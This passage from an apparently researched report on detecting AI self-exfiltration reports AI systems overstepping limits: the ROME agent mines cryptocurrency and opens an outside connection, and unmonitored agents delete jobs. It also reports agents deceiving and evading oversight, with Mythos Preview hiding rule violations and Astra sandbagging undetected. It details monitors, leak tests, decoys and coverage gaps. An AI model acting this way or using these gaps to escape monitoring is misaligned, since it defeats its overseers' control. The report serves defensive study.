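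| Model | Attacker without the seed: median answers until the alarm | Attacker with the seed: streams caught at the low, middle and high leak rate | High leak rate, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% | 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.030 |

The test caught every stream from the attacker without the seed and raised no alarm on any harmless stream. Very little data would have leaked before detection. If the company checked one answer in 10,000, the service would have sent 140,000 answers by the time 14 had been checked. At the leak rate in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test, those 140,000 answers would have contained about 0.6 megabytes of hidden data.

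Results against the attacker with the seed depended on the model. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models, produced three to four times as many harmless mismatches per token as the other two models, which made it easier for the attacker to hide weights. The researchers note that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. But a company can't assume that a test that works on one of its models will work on another.

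These results make it worth keeping the seed off the inference server, for example by choosing tokens on a separate machine. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker gained full control of the server. In both attacks, an accomplice posing as a customer also needed to see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, which would block the attacks as tested, but not necessarily every attack of this kind.

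The researchers also applied the original paper's three classes to the same streams, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. That rule raised an alarm on 98% of harmless streams for Llama-3.2-3B and on all of them for the other three models. It missed every stream from the attacker without the seed, because that attacker's tokens failed the likelihood test but not the rank test. One of the researchers, Warr, works at Anthropic and helped design the original scheme.

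The false alarms are consistent with the original paper's per-token rate of less than 0.01%. For Llama-3.2-3B, they imply that about four of the 250 harmless answers contained a dangerous token. The 250 answers had 52,367 tokens, so if each of the four had one dangerous token, the rate was about 0.008%. A rule that is right about almost every token can still be useless as an alarm if a single error sets it off. The original paper never proposed using the rule that way, and a rule that also counted suspicious tokens might do better.

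### What would 0.03 bits per token amount to?

The fastest leak that the test missed in every stream was 0.0304 bits per token, in Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model (eight trillion bits) would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens. A service that writes 250 billion tokens a day would need almost three years, even if every answer carried hidden data. If the thief first compressed the weights 14-fold, as in the experiment on a small Qwen model, sending them would take about 75 days.

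Nobody has shown that such a leak would stay hidden for that long, since each test stream had only about 70,000 tokens. But watching for longer might not help, because evidence builds up only if tampered answers produce "yes" results at a higher rate than the upper estimate for harmless ones. A larger set of harmless answers would lower that estimate. In the example with an observed rate of 4%, ten times as many answers would reduce it from 13% to about 6%.

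Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't protect secrets as small as an encryption key. At 0.0304 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits into about 8,400 tokens, or some thirty answers of the length in the test.

The 1% limit on false alarms has conditions too. It applies to one stream, so a company that ran a separate test for each of a million customers could expect up to 10,000 false alarms. It also holds only while the traffic resembles the harmless answers collected at the start. If customers begin asking different kinds of questions, or engineers change the chips or the software, the company has to measure the harmless rates again. And if somebody tampered with the server before the company collected those answers, the test would treat the tampering as normal.

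The experiments were easier than real use in at least one respect, because the researchers generated answers one at a time. A commercial server handles many together, and the changing groups add noise. The researchers tested no model with more than 32 billion weights.

### When the model itself means to reveal the weights

If a model has tampered with the server software that chooses its tokens, the replay used in inference verification can expose the change, unless the model has also changed the verification server or the log. Replacing the weights with an altered version would also cause mismatches, provided the trusted copy predates the change.

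But the method offers no protection if an untampered model outputs its own weights. The verification server would run the same model with the same seed and get the same text, so every token would pass. The check tests only whether the model produced the answer, not whether it should have, so it would also pass a password the model put in its answer or a message worded for another copy to understand.

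Hiding weights in ordinary answers is harder than it sounds, because a model uses its weights to compute an answer but can't read them as a list of numbers. A tool would have to open the weight file, which is outside the agent's sandbox, and feed its contents to the model as text. The record of the model's requests would then contain pieces of the weights.

The amount of text would also be hard to overlook. Even at 17 bits per token, a one-terabyte model would fill about 470 billion tokens, nearly two days' output for the whole example service. The text would read as gibberish, so a perplexity filter would be well suited to catching it, although such a filter is weak against a tampered server that writes natural text.

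## What can access logs, decoys and the model's own reasoning reveal?

Limits on outgoing data and checks on answers work only once the weights are leaving. Before that, a person or model has to open the weights file, and may first have to gain permissions they don't normally have. Recording these steps gives a developer an earlier warning. If a model is making the attempt, its written reasoning may reveal the plan even before it opens the file.

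### Who opened the weights

A storage system can record every read of the weights, including the account, machine and program involved and the amount of data read. Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3 describes collecting its security logs in one place, where software analyses them and raises alerts for unusual activity. An alert for accounts or machines that haven't read the file before would catch an agent using an engineer's credentials from a new machine. It would also go off during ordinary work, such as when a researcher loads an old model for the first time to compare it with a new one, or when hundreds of machines in a new data centre read the file on the same day.

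Two-person approval gives the security team a record to compare with the access log. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. If every permitted read has a matching approval, a read without one is suspicious even when it comes from a familiar account. However, a week-long experiment could also raise suspicion if it crashes and tries to reload the weights after its approval expires.

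Requiring two people to approve every restart of an inference server is impractical, so automated accounts need other rules. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists two that could help. Anthropic's systems reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials, and they prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. A rejected request is a useful sign of stolen credentials, but it can also come from an engineer who forgot to register a new machine.

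According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic has since reduced standing access to the systems that hold weights, so fewer legitimate readers appear in the access log. But Anthropic's risk report says that Mythos Preview itself occasionally receives fairly sensitive access, and an agent with valid permission would look normal in the log.

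### Unusual programs and new privileges

A host sensor is software that records what happens on one machine, such as which programs start, what started them, and whether they gain new privileges. OpenAI is adding these sensors to its research machines to detect unusual workloads and privilege escalation, in which a program gains rights that nobody gave it. The most serious case is usually when a program gains administrator access, which lets it read and change almost anything on the machine.

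These sensors should work best on inference servers, which do much the same work all day, so a compression program starting there would stand out. Research machines run new code constantly, and a harmless job can look like an intrusion when it installs software with administrator rights, inspects another program's memory to find a bug, or converts a model to a smaller format.

Some alerts will correctly identify violations that are not attempts at theft. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally got around technical obstacles by ignoring instructions, usually openly and apparently to finish its task. When a sensor flags such an agent for taking extra privileges, someone still has to find out why the agent took them.

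A sensor that raises no alerts may be broken, so OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work. Staff need to be able to recognise these tests, which will otherwise add to the false alarms.

### Decoy models

A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it deserves attention. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to make one from a model file. A security engineer registers a unique internet hostname, then adds to the file a short piece of code that looks up this name whenever someone loads the model. The engineer puts the file in a private folder under a tempting name. If an intruder loads it, the lookup triggers an alert that identifies the decoy and the folder it came from.

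NVIDIA's alarm works with Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens it. That ability is normally a security risk, and NVIDIA prefers safer formats where a company can use them. With a safer format, the developer could instead set an alert in the storage log for any read of the decoy. A nightly backup reads every file in a folder without loading any models, so it would falsely trigger the storage alert but not NVIDIA's alarm. A program that loads every model in a folder to list their properties would falsely trigger both.

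NVIDIA says that well-placed decoys produce few false alarms and need almost no maintenance, but gives no measurements. Many of RAND's experts were more doubtful about decoys. Agents may cause more false alarms. An employee who knows where the current models are has no need to search, but an agent told to "find the latest version" might open every plausible file, including the decoys. Anthropic and OpenAI both list decoys among their defences, but neither says whether any contain imitation weights.

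### How a second model reads the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads this text for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the method exposed models that subverted tests in coding tasks, deceived users, or gave up on hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that the method can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final answers alone.

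The model's reasoning is especially useful when an action has several possible explanations. A command that lists the contents of a storage folder could be part of a backup or the start of a theft, and the model may have written down which it is.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual procedure for offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads transcripts of agents' work after they have acted and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

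Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes two such monitors, both based on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning and commands, and covers all of this output from the company's most common agent software. The second also reads the prompts the agent was responding to. It checks everything the first monitor flags, a quarter of the actions in that software, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

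Sampling a quarter of the actions is enough to catch most long episodes. If an agent takes ten suspicious actions and the monitor reads a random quarter of all actions, it has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them. If the monitor reads 0.2% of all actions, the chance is about 2%. A blog post on a later report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

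The post also describes agents that no monitor covered. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

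A Claude model that monitors another Claude model might deliberately overlook misconduct. Anthropic's researchers personally read transcripts from training and testing for tens of hours, and found few important misses and no sign of intentional tampering with scores. They also gave models staged chances to cover for another copy of themselves and saw nothing concerning, though they concede the scenarios probably weren't very realistic.

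### How much do the monitors catch?

Anthropic tested both monitors on staged misconduct and measured how often they flagged ordinary traffic. Some of the tests came from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent must do a normal task while secretly completing a harmful side task.

| Material | Flagged by the output monitor | Flagged by the monitor that also reads prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, agent reasons in writing | 96% | 97% |
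| SHADE-Arena, agent doesn't reason in writing | Not reported | 94% |
| Artificial examples of misconduct | 72% | 100% |
| Linux tasks in which Mythos Preview achieved a side objective (69 cases) | Not reported | 93% |
| A set of 20 hard cases, each tested three times | Not reported | 87% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% | 1% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the monitors saw different examples. The 72% comes from single outputs, and the misses included cases where the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it. On much longer versions of the 20 hard cases, the rate fell from 87% to 63%. None of these tests measures attempts to copy weights specifically.

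Anthropic doesn't say how many flags on ordinary traffic were mistakes, but even if all of them were, the false-alarm rate would be only about 1%. When Anthropic let the prompt-reading monitor reason in writing before deciding, its detection rate on the Linux tasks rose from 70% to 93%, but the share of ordinary traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%.

Monitoring can also catch behaviour that tests before release miss. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code under particular conditions. The company's audit found nothing wrong, but its monitoring detected the behaviour.

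### A million sessions a day

In the earlier illustration, scaled to a million agent sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alerts daily, and a rate of 1%, closer to Anthropic's figures, would produce 10,000. Real cases would be far fewer. In Anthropic's traffic, the monitors found Mythos Preview being dishonest about breaking rules, or trying to make the violations harder to notice, in fewer than two of every million outputs, and attempts to copy the weights should be rarer still.

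Nobody can read 1,000 transcripts a day carefully, so Anthropic uses a second stage that filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarises what remains. For the prompt-reading monitor, this stage removes 95% of the flags. In the example, it would reduce 1,000 harmless alerts to 50, which one person could read in about eight hours at ten minutes each. With 10,000 alerts, 500 would remain, which would take about ten people a day to read.

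The second stage also loses some real cases. When Anthropic added five transcripts of staged attacks to a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them to reviewers. If a first stage catches nine in ten real attempts and a second stage forwards four in five of those, reviewers will see only 72% of the attempts. Outside tests, the second stage failed to forward two incidents the monitors had flagged, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs, probably because that stage concentrates on more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many real cases they remove. After filtering, researchers read around 50 sessions a week.

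The access log could help a developer decide which alerts to read first. Suppose there are a million harmless sessions a day, of which 0.1% set off the reasoning monitor and, independently, 0.1% set off an alert on the weights file. On average, only one harmless session a day would set off both. In practice there would be more, because an unusual research project can set off both. A session that does so should go straight to a person, but the developer shouldn't ignore sessions that set off only one. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of attempts, only 81% of attempts will set off both.

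### How quickly people hear about it

OpenAI's plan allows half an hour to notify staff and another half hour to rule out a false alarm before a pause, which is much faster than a weekly review. The most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on software that stops an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

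These are goals, measured from when the monitor flags a concern. If the monitor checks a transcript an hour after the activity, an alert could reach staff 90 minutes after it happened and still meet the goal. OpenAI says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's monitoring used to concentrate on employees' coding agents. The company plans to extend it to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors complete records of the model's work internally, including its reasoning. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, where Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares the two models but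 doesn't measure the monitoring's detection rate or false-alarm rate.

Even a correct alert may come too late if the action can't be undone. Anthropic says after-the-fact monitoring is unsuitable for such actions, and mentions copying the weights as a case where a fast attack could be very damaging. Some of its most autonomous agents therefore run with a classifier that can block actions before they happen, and others run in a sandbox. Anthropic hadn't tested either safeguard against self-exfiltration, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them.

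### Would a monitor catch self-exfiltration?

Anthropic thinks that a model would need considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems to copy its weights out unnoticed. The company expects that the model would have to discuss something this complex in its reasoning, would probably take several suspicious steps early on, and might fail the first time. If it failed, the monitors would catch the attempt, and Anthropic could strengthen its defences before the next one.

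Yet the same report rates internal monitoring and weight security as only "weak" reasons for confidence about self-exfiltration. It rates two other reasons as "moderate": Mythos Preview probably isn't inclined to try, and an escaped copy could probably do only limited harm.

Part of the case for monitoring depends on how many attempts a model would make. Suppose it has *n* good opportunities and takes each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

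chance of exactly one attempt = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that a model makes exactly one attempt is highest when it averages one attempt across all its opportunities. With many opportunities, that highest chance is only about 37%, so the model is more likely to make either no attempt or more than one. Anthropic takes this as support for its view that a model which attacked once would probably attack again.

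The calculation doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the remaining 63% includes a 37% chance of no attempt and only a 26% chance of two or more. If the model makes at least one attempt, there is a 58% chance that it makes no others. Repeated attempts become likely only if the average number of attempts is higher. With an average of three, a model that tried once would try again about 84% of the time. Another attempt gives the developer a second chance only if the first one failed or the developer stopped it in time.

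Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report because of recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company still argued that staff would catch a self-exfiltration attempt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future attempts. He pointed out that the company hadn't noticed unintended internet access during its own evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review.

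That example shows a gap in the monitors' coverage more than an inability to recognise misconduct. According to the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic's offline monitoring didn't cover most evaluations. The distinction would hardly matter if a model tried to copy its weights, though, because even a good monitor can't detect an attempt by an agent it isn't connected to.

### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

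A monitor can find a plan in the model's reasoning only if the model writes it there. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial" decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI uses *monitorability* to mean how much incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour the reasoning contains, according to the system card quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

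OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. In tests that encouraged Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid messages in unrelated text, and suggested that the risk may therefore mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning, which would leave a long and difficult theft easier to detect. OpenAI also stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

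The decline makes some of the reassuring results harder to interpret. If the flags in the simulated coding tasks depended partly on the model's reasoning, Astra may have received fewer because it behaved better, because its reasoning revealed less, or both. Earlier in 2026, METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to evade monitors that read their reasoning, but its evidence predates Astra's release.

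Anthropic has seen a change in the same direction with Mythos Preview, which appeared more reliable than earlier models at keeping things out of its written reasoning when asked to. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job companies now give it.

New model designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its calculation without producing text. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

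Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising models for "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intentions. A company that trained a model to avoid its monitor's flags could therefore see fewer alerts without any drop in misconduct. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed its models' reasoning to such grading pressure "quite a lot".

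A model still has to act to copy its weights, and its actions leave evidence that doesn't depend on what it writes. In Anthropic's SHADE-Arena tests, the monitor caught 94% of agents that did no written reasoning, compared with 97% of those that did. OpenAI found that reasoning can be far more informative than actions, which suggests that the gap is wider in other settings. It should be widest for deliberately poor work, which can look exactly like an honest mistake. Self-exfiltration is easier to detect from actions alone, because the agent has to open a known file and move it, and access and network logs record both steps.

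When an agent's reasoning is uninformative, the developer can't use it to notice a plan before the agent acts. Alerts are also harder to resolve, because a researcher's unusual experiment and an agent's attempted theft may begin with the same read of the same file. One substitute is to require an approved plan for each job, stating in advance which weights it needs, why, and where any copies will go. The security team can then compare the agent's actions with that plan.

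## How would anyone notice a model acquiring computing power elsewhere?

A stolen copy of the weights does nothing until a machine runs it, and few machines can run a large model at a useful speed. The machine has to read the weights for every token the model generates. If a one-terabyte model uses all its weights for each token, and they are stored on an ordinary computer's disk that delivers five gigabytes per second, each token would take 200 seconds and a 500-token answer would take more than a day. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, so they would run faster, but still too slowly for an agent with much to do.

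Accelerators, the chips that do most AI work, have built-in memory several hundred times as fast as that disk. A copy therefore needs enough accelerators to hold all its weights in that memory. The weights can stay in storage until enough accelerators are available, provided somebody keeps the file, so a shortage of chips delays the harm without ruling it out.

### What a copy needs, and what that costs

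Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. That leaves only 40 gigabytes for working space, which holds the text the model is processing. Since H100s usually come in servers of eight, 16 is a more realistic number. A copy compressed to a quarter of its size takes up 250 gigabytes and fits on four, with 70 gigabytes to spare.

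Newer chips have more memory, so a copy of the weights needs fewer of them. The table gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the weights. It uses the prices that Nebius, which rents out accelerators, has charged since 1 October 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

| Accelerator | Memory | Price per chip per hour | Full copy (1,000 GB) | Copy at a quarter of the size (250 GB) |
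|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $4.50 | 13 chips, $58.50 an hour | 4 chips, $18.00 an hour |
| H200 | 141 GB | $5.40 | 8 chips, $43.20 an hour | 2 chips, $10.80 an hour |
| B200 | 180 GB | $8.50 | 6 chips, $51.00 an hour | 2 chips, $17.00 an hour |
| B300 | 288 GB | $9.50 | 4 chips, $38.00 an hour | 1 chip, $9.50 an hour |

Running a full copy would cost about $27,000 to $42,000 a month. Other companies charge less. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites August data showing an H100 renting for close to $3 an hour, or about $28,000 a month for 13. Rental prices change quickly. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level early in the year, then climbed well above it.

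The largest models would cost much more to run. If Goedecke's guess of twenty or thirty B300s for Claude Mythos is right, running a copy would cost between $137,000 and $205,000 a month at Nebius' prices. A model would have to earn that money, steal it or get someone else to pay, and any of these could attract attention.

An agent that runs only its loop software elsewhere and leaves its weights on the developer's servers needs no accelerator. At Nebius' prices, a small machine with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory costs about 13 cents an hour, or $95 a month. Checks based on cost or unusual hardware would miss it. The developer has a better chance of noticing the agent's calls to its inference servers.

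### What the developer can see

An agent has to contact a provider to rent a machine, so the log of outgoing connections is a good place to start. If a sandbox has no reason to use outside services, one visit to a cloud company's sign-up page is suspicious. The same visit means less elsewhere on the network, because AI developers are large customers of cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, also runs Claude at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an alarm for every connection to these companies would go off constantly. The security team needs to know which cloud account each connection used. An account that doesn't belong to the developer is worth investigating, though it will often be for an employee's side project.

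New keys are another sign. A key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account without a person logging in. If an agent creates one in the developer's own cloud account, the provider's log records when and by which user, and the developer can check whether anyone asked for it. If the agent opens a new account with an outside provider, the only trace on the developer's systems might be a confirmation email or text message.

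A payment of $42,000 a month would be too small to notice in a frontier developer's total computing bill. Checking each charge against an approved order would work better, but it would find only computing that the developer pays for. An agent might pay with its own earnings or use someone else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with a third party's cloud container. When the machine belongs to someone else, the account's owner is more likely than the developer to notice, perhaps from the bill.

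An agent can also use the developer's own accelerators for computing power, without signing up for anything. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, lists what should be running, while power meters and usage counters show which chips are busy. A busy chip with no assigned job is a strong sign of misuse, although a scheduler fault could produce the same result. Comparing the two doesn't help if an agent misuses chips that were properly assigned to it, because those chips are supposed to be busy. An agent at Alibaba did this during its own training.

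### The ROME agent

ROME is a model that researchers trained to carry out software tasks on Alibaba's cloud. Its training included reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, confirms later press reports that the model diverted training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

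Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which filters traffic between networks, alerted the team to a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

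The violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with server and training records. The unusual traffic always coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions behind the traffic.

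ROME had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could let an outside computer in. The task instructions didn't ask for this or for mining, and the tasks didn't require either. The researchers describe both as side effects of reinforcement learning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that after the incident, the researchers tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training. The researchers and Alibaba did not immediately answer Axios' questions.

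This account comes from ROME's own developers and includes no dates or amounts, so readers can't calculate how long the agent had been mining before the first alert or how much computing power it used. The account also doesn't quote the agent's commands or reasoning, so outsiders can't assess the explanation. ROME didn't copy its weights, and the paper doesn't report that it rented any machines.

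The case is still useful to defenders because an ordinary alarm detected the mining. Cloud companies have long looked for cryptocurrency mining, since intruders often do it with stolen accounts. The firewall detected the traffic that mining produces, not the loss of accelerator time. It might have missed the agent using the same chips for something with no distinctive traffic, such as running another copy of a model.

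The team took longer to find the cause than to notice the symptom. The agent kept breaking the rules in later runs while the team looked for a misconfiguration or an intruder. A developer could shorten this delay by labelling every outgoing connection with the training episode that produced it, so that the team can identify the agent from the first alert. Pausing the run at the first severe alert would also help, whatever the cause.

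One detected case can't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed. The risk extends beyond training, because the small rogue deployments that METR considered plausible would also run on accelerators the developer already owns.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows the name a customer gave, their payment method, their login locations and the machines they rent, and it can measure how much data they send and receive. A copied frontier model would probably appear as one very large upload, followed by weeks of steady work on a fixed group of accelerators, with small amounts of text going in and out.

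To a cloud provider, a start-up that offers a chatbot based on an open model looks almost the same as a model that has copied itself onto rented chips. Both upload a huge file and then keep their chips busy day and night. To tell them apart, the provider would have to know which model was running, and customers with confidential work don't want their provider to look. A developer could give providers a fingerprint of its weights, a short code calculated from the file, to compare with what customers upload. But any change to the file, including routine conversion to a smaller format, produces a different code.

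Cloud providers have good reason to look for fraud, since they eventually lose money when a customer uses a stolen card or an intruder mines cryptocurrency on a customer's account. Large providers therefore usually give new accounts little or no access to their most powerful accelerators until the customer requests it, which allows a person or a program to check what the chips are for. Providers would have much less reason to investigate a copied model that paid on time.

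No tested method appears to exist for telling a rogue copy from an ordinary customer. The simulated identity checks in RepliBench measured models' abilities rather than whether a provider would notice them. A fairer test would need a provider's cooperation. A developer could have an agent rent accelerators under realistic conditions and run a harmless open model on them, without telling the provider's fraud team which account the agent was using. The test would measure how long the team took to find the account and how many innocent customers it suspected.

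### Must providers check who their customers are?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had to collect at least each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024). Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duty, and providers would have had to certify every year that they and their resellers complied.

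The government accepted comments on the rule until 29 April 2024 and doesn't seem to have finished it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation worldwide, still lists the comments as being processed. Neither source lists the rule as withdrawn.

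If the rule had taken effect, it would have given investigators a name and a payment trail for more accounts, but it probably wouldn't have revealed a copied model directly. The proposal also required reporting foreign customers, but only when their work could result in training a large AI model with dangerous cyber abilities. A copy only has to run the finished model, which involves no training.

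A newer US rule does cover renting access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security brought it into force on 19 November 2026 to stop companies in China and certain other countries from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have links to those countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must presume it needs a licence.

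These checks cover a customer's nationality and ownership, and apply only above a certain amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", the government's measure of chip performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A one-terabyte model needs 13, less than 2% of that. Its chips wouldn't count towards the threshold anyway if the copy's account had no apparent link to a listed country.

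The rule may still, as a side effect, help investigators search for a stolen model. Data centres often sell capacity through intermediaries, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may not be able to learn from existing contracts who their customers' customers are or how they use the machines. Some operators will now have to find out. Once they keep these records for export control, an investigator could ask for them. For now, though, neither rule obliges an American provider to verify the identity of everyone who rents a dozen accelerators from it.

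### Could anyone find the copies and shut them down?

In 2024, METR analyzed what it called rogue replication, in which copies of a model escape human control, earn money, acquire machines and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to this on a large scale. For example, it estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. METR didn't expect basic identity checks to keep the agents from getting chips. After speaking to specialists, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their machines from the authorities by spreading them over many sites.

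Renting thirteen H100s, enough to run one full copy, costs about $512,000 a year at Nebius' rate, so every $100 million of income would pay for almost 200 copies. Each copy could work on many tasks at once, just as an inference server handles requests from many customers.

People who find METR's conclusion plausible compare such agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which governments have rarely eliminated. If the agents worked in separate cells, finding one wouldn't necessarily expose the others. If there were 100 cells and investigators had a 95% chance of finding each one within a year, five would go undetected on average. If the chances were independent, investigators would find all 100 less than 1% of the time.

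This argument is weakest in assuming that cells of copies would operate independently, because copies of one model tend to do things the same way. If they all configure their machines alike, or make the same mistake when paying for computing power, investigators who find one copy know what to look for in the rest. Defenders of the argument accept that each cell would need to work out its own security, but they think this would take skill, not superhuman ability.

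Defenders of the claim say only that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate entirely. They don't claim that such agents would control most of the world's accelerators or be able to take over, and they expect the agents' position to worsen as governments and companies handle powerful chips with more care.

Whether anyone would notice depends most on how much hardware each copy needs. The chips that run a large model exchange data for every token, so they have to be close together with fast connections between them. A frontier model split across thousands of home computers would run too slowly to be useful. Each hidden site would need a dozen or more H100s, or several newer chips, along with the electricity to run them. A model that fits on one chip could be hidden in far more places, so compression also makes a stolen copy harder to find.

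Earning the money also creates evidence. Fraud victims complain to their banks and the police, and investigators already know how to trace payments from fraud to companies that rent out chips. This may lead them to an account long before anyone realises a model is behind it. They might then treat the case as ordinary crime, close that account and not look for other copies, much as Alibaba's team at first looked for an ordinary intruder. A developer that knows or suspects it has lost a model should therefore tell the police and cloud companies quickly, even if this is embarrassing.

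Shutting down some copies isn't enough if the rest multiply faster than the authorities remove them. If the number of copies doubled every three months, it would grow by about 26% a month, and the authorities would have to remove more than a fifth of all copies each month to keep the total from rising. METR's view that most sites could stay hidden is based on expert judgement, not a trial, so there is no measured removal rate to compare with that threshold.

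## How well did detection work in the incidents of 2026?

As far as is publicly known, none of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 involved copied weights. They are still evidence about detection, because agents took credentials, gained privileges, reached the internet and used other people's computers, which could also be steps in self-exfiltration.

The most informative case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates each of the company's alarms. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied what the agents did and how they reasoned.

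The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Warnings from May to early July

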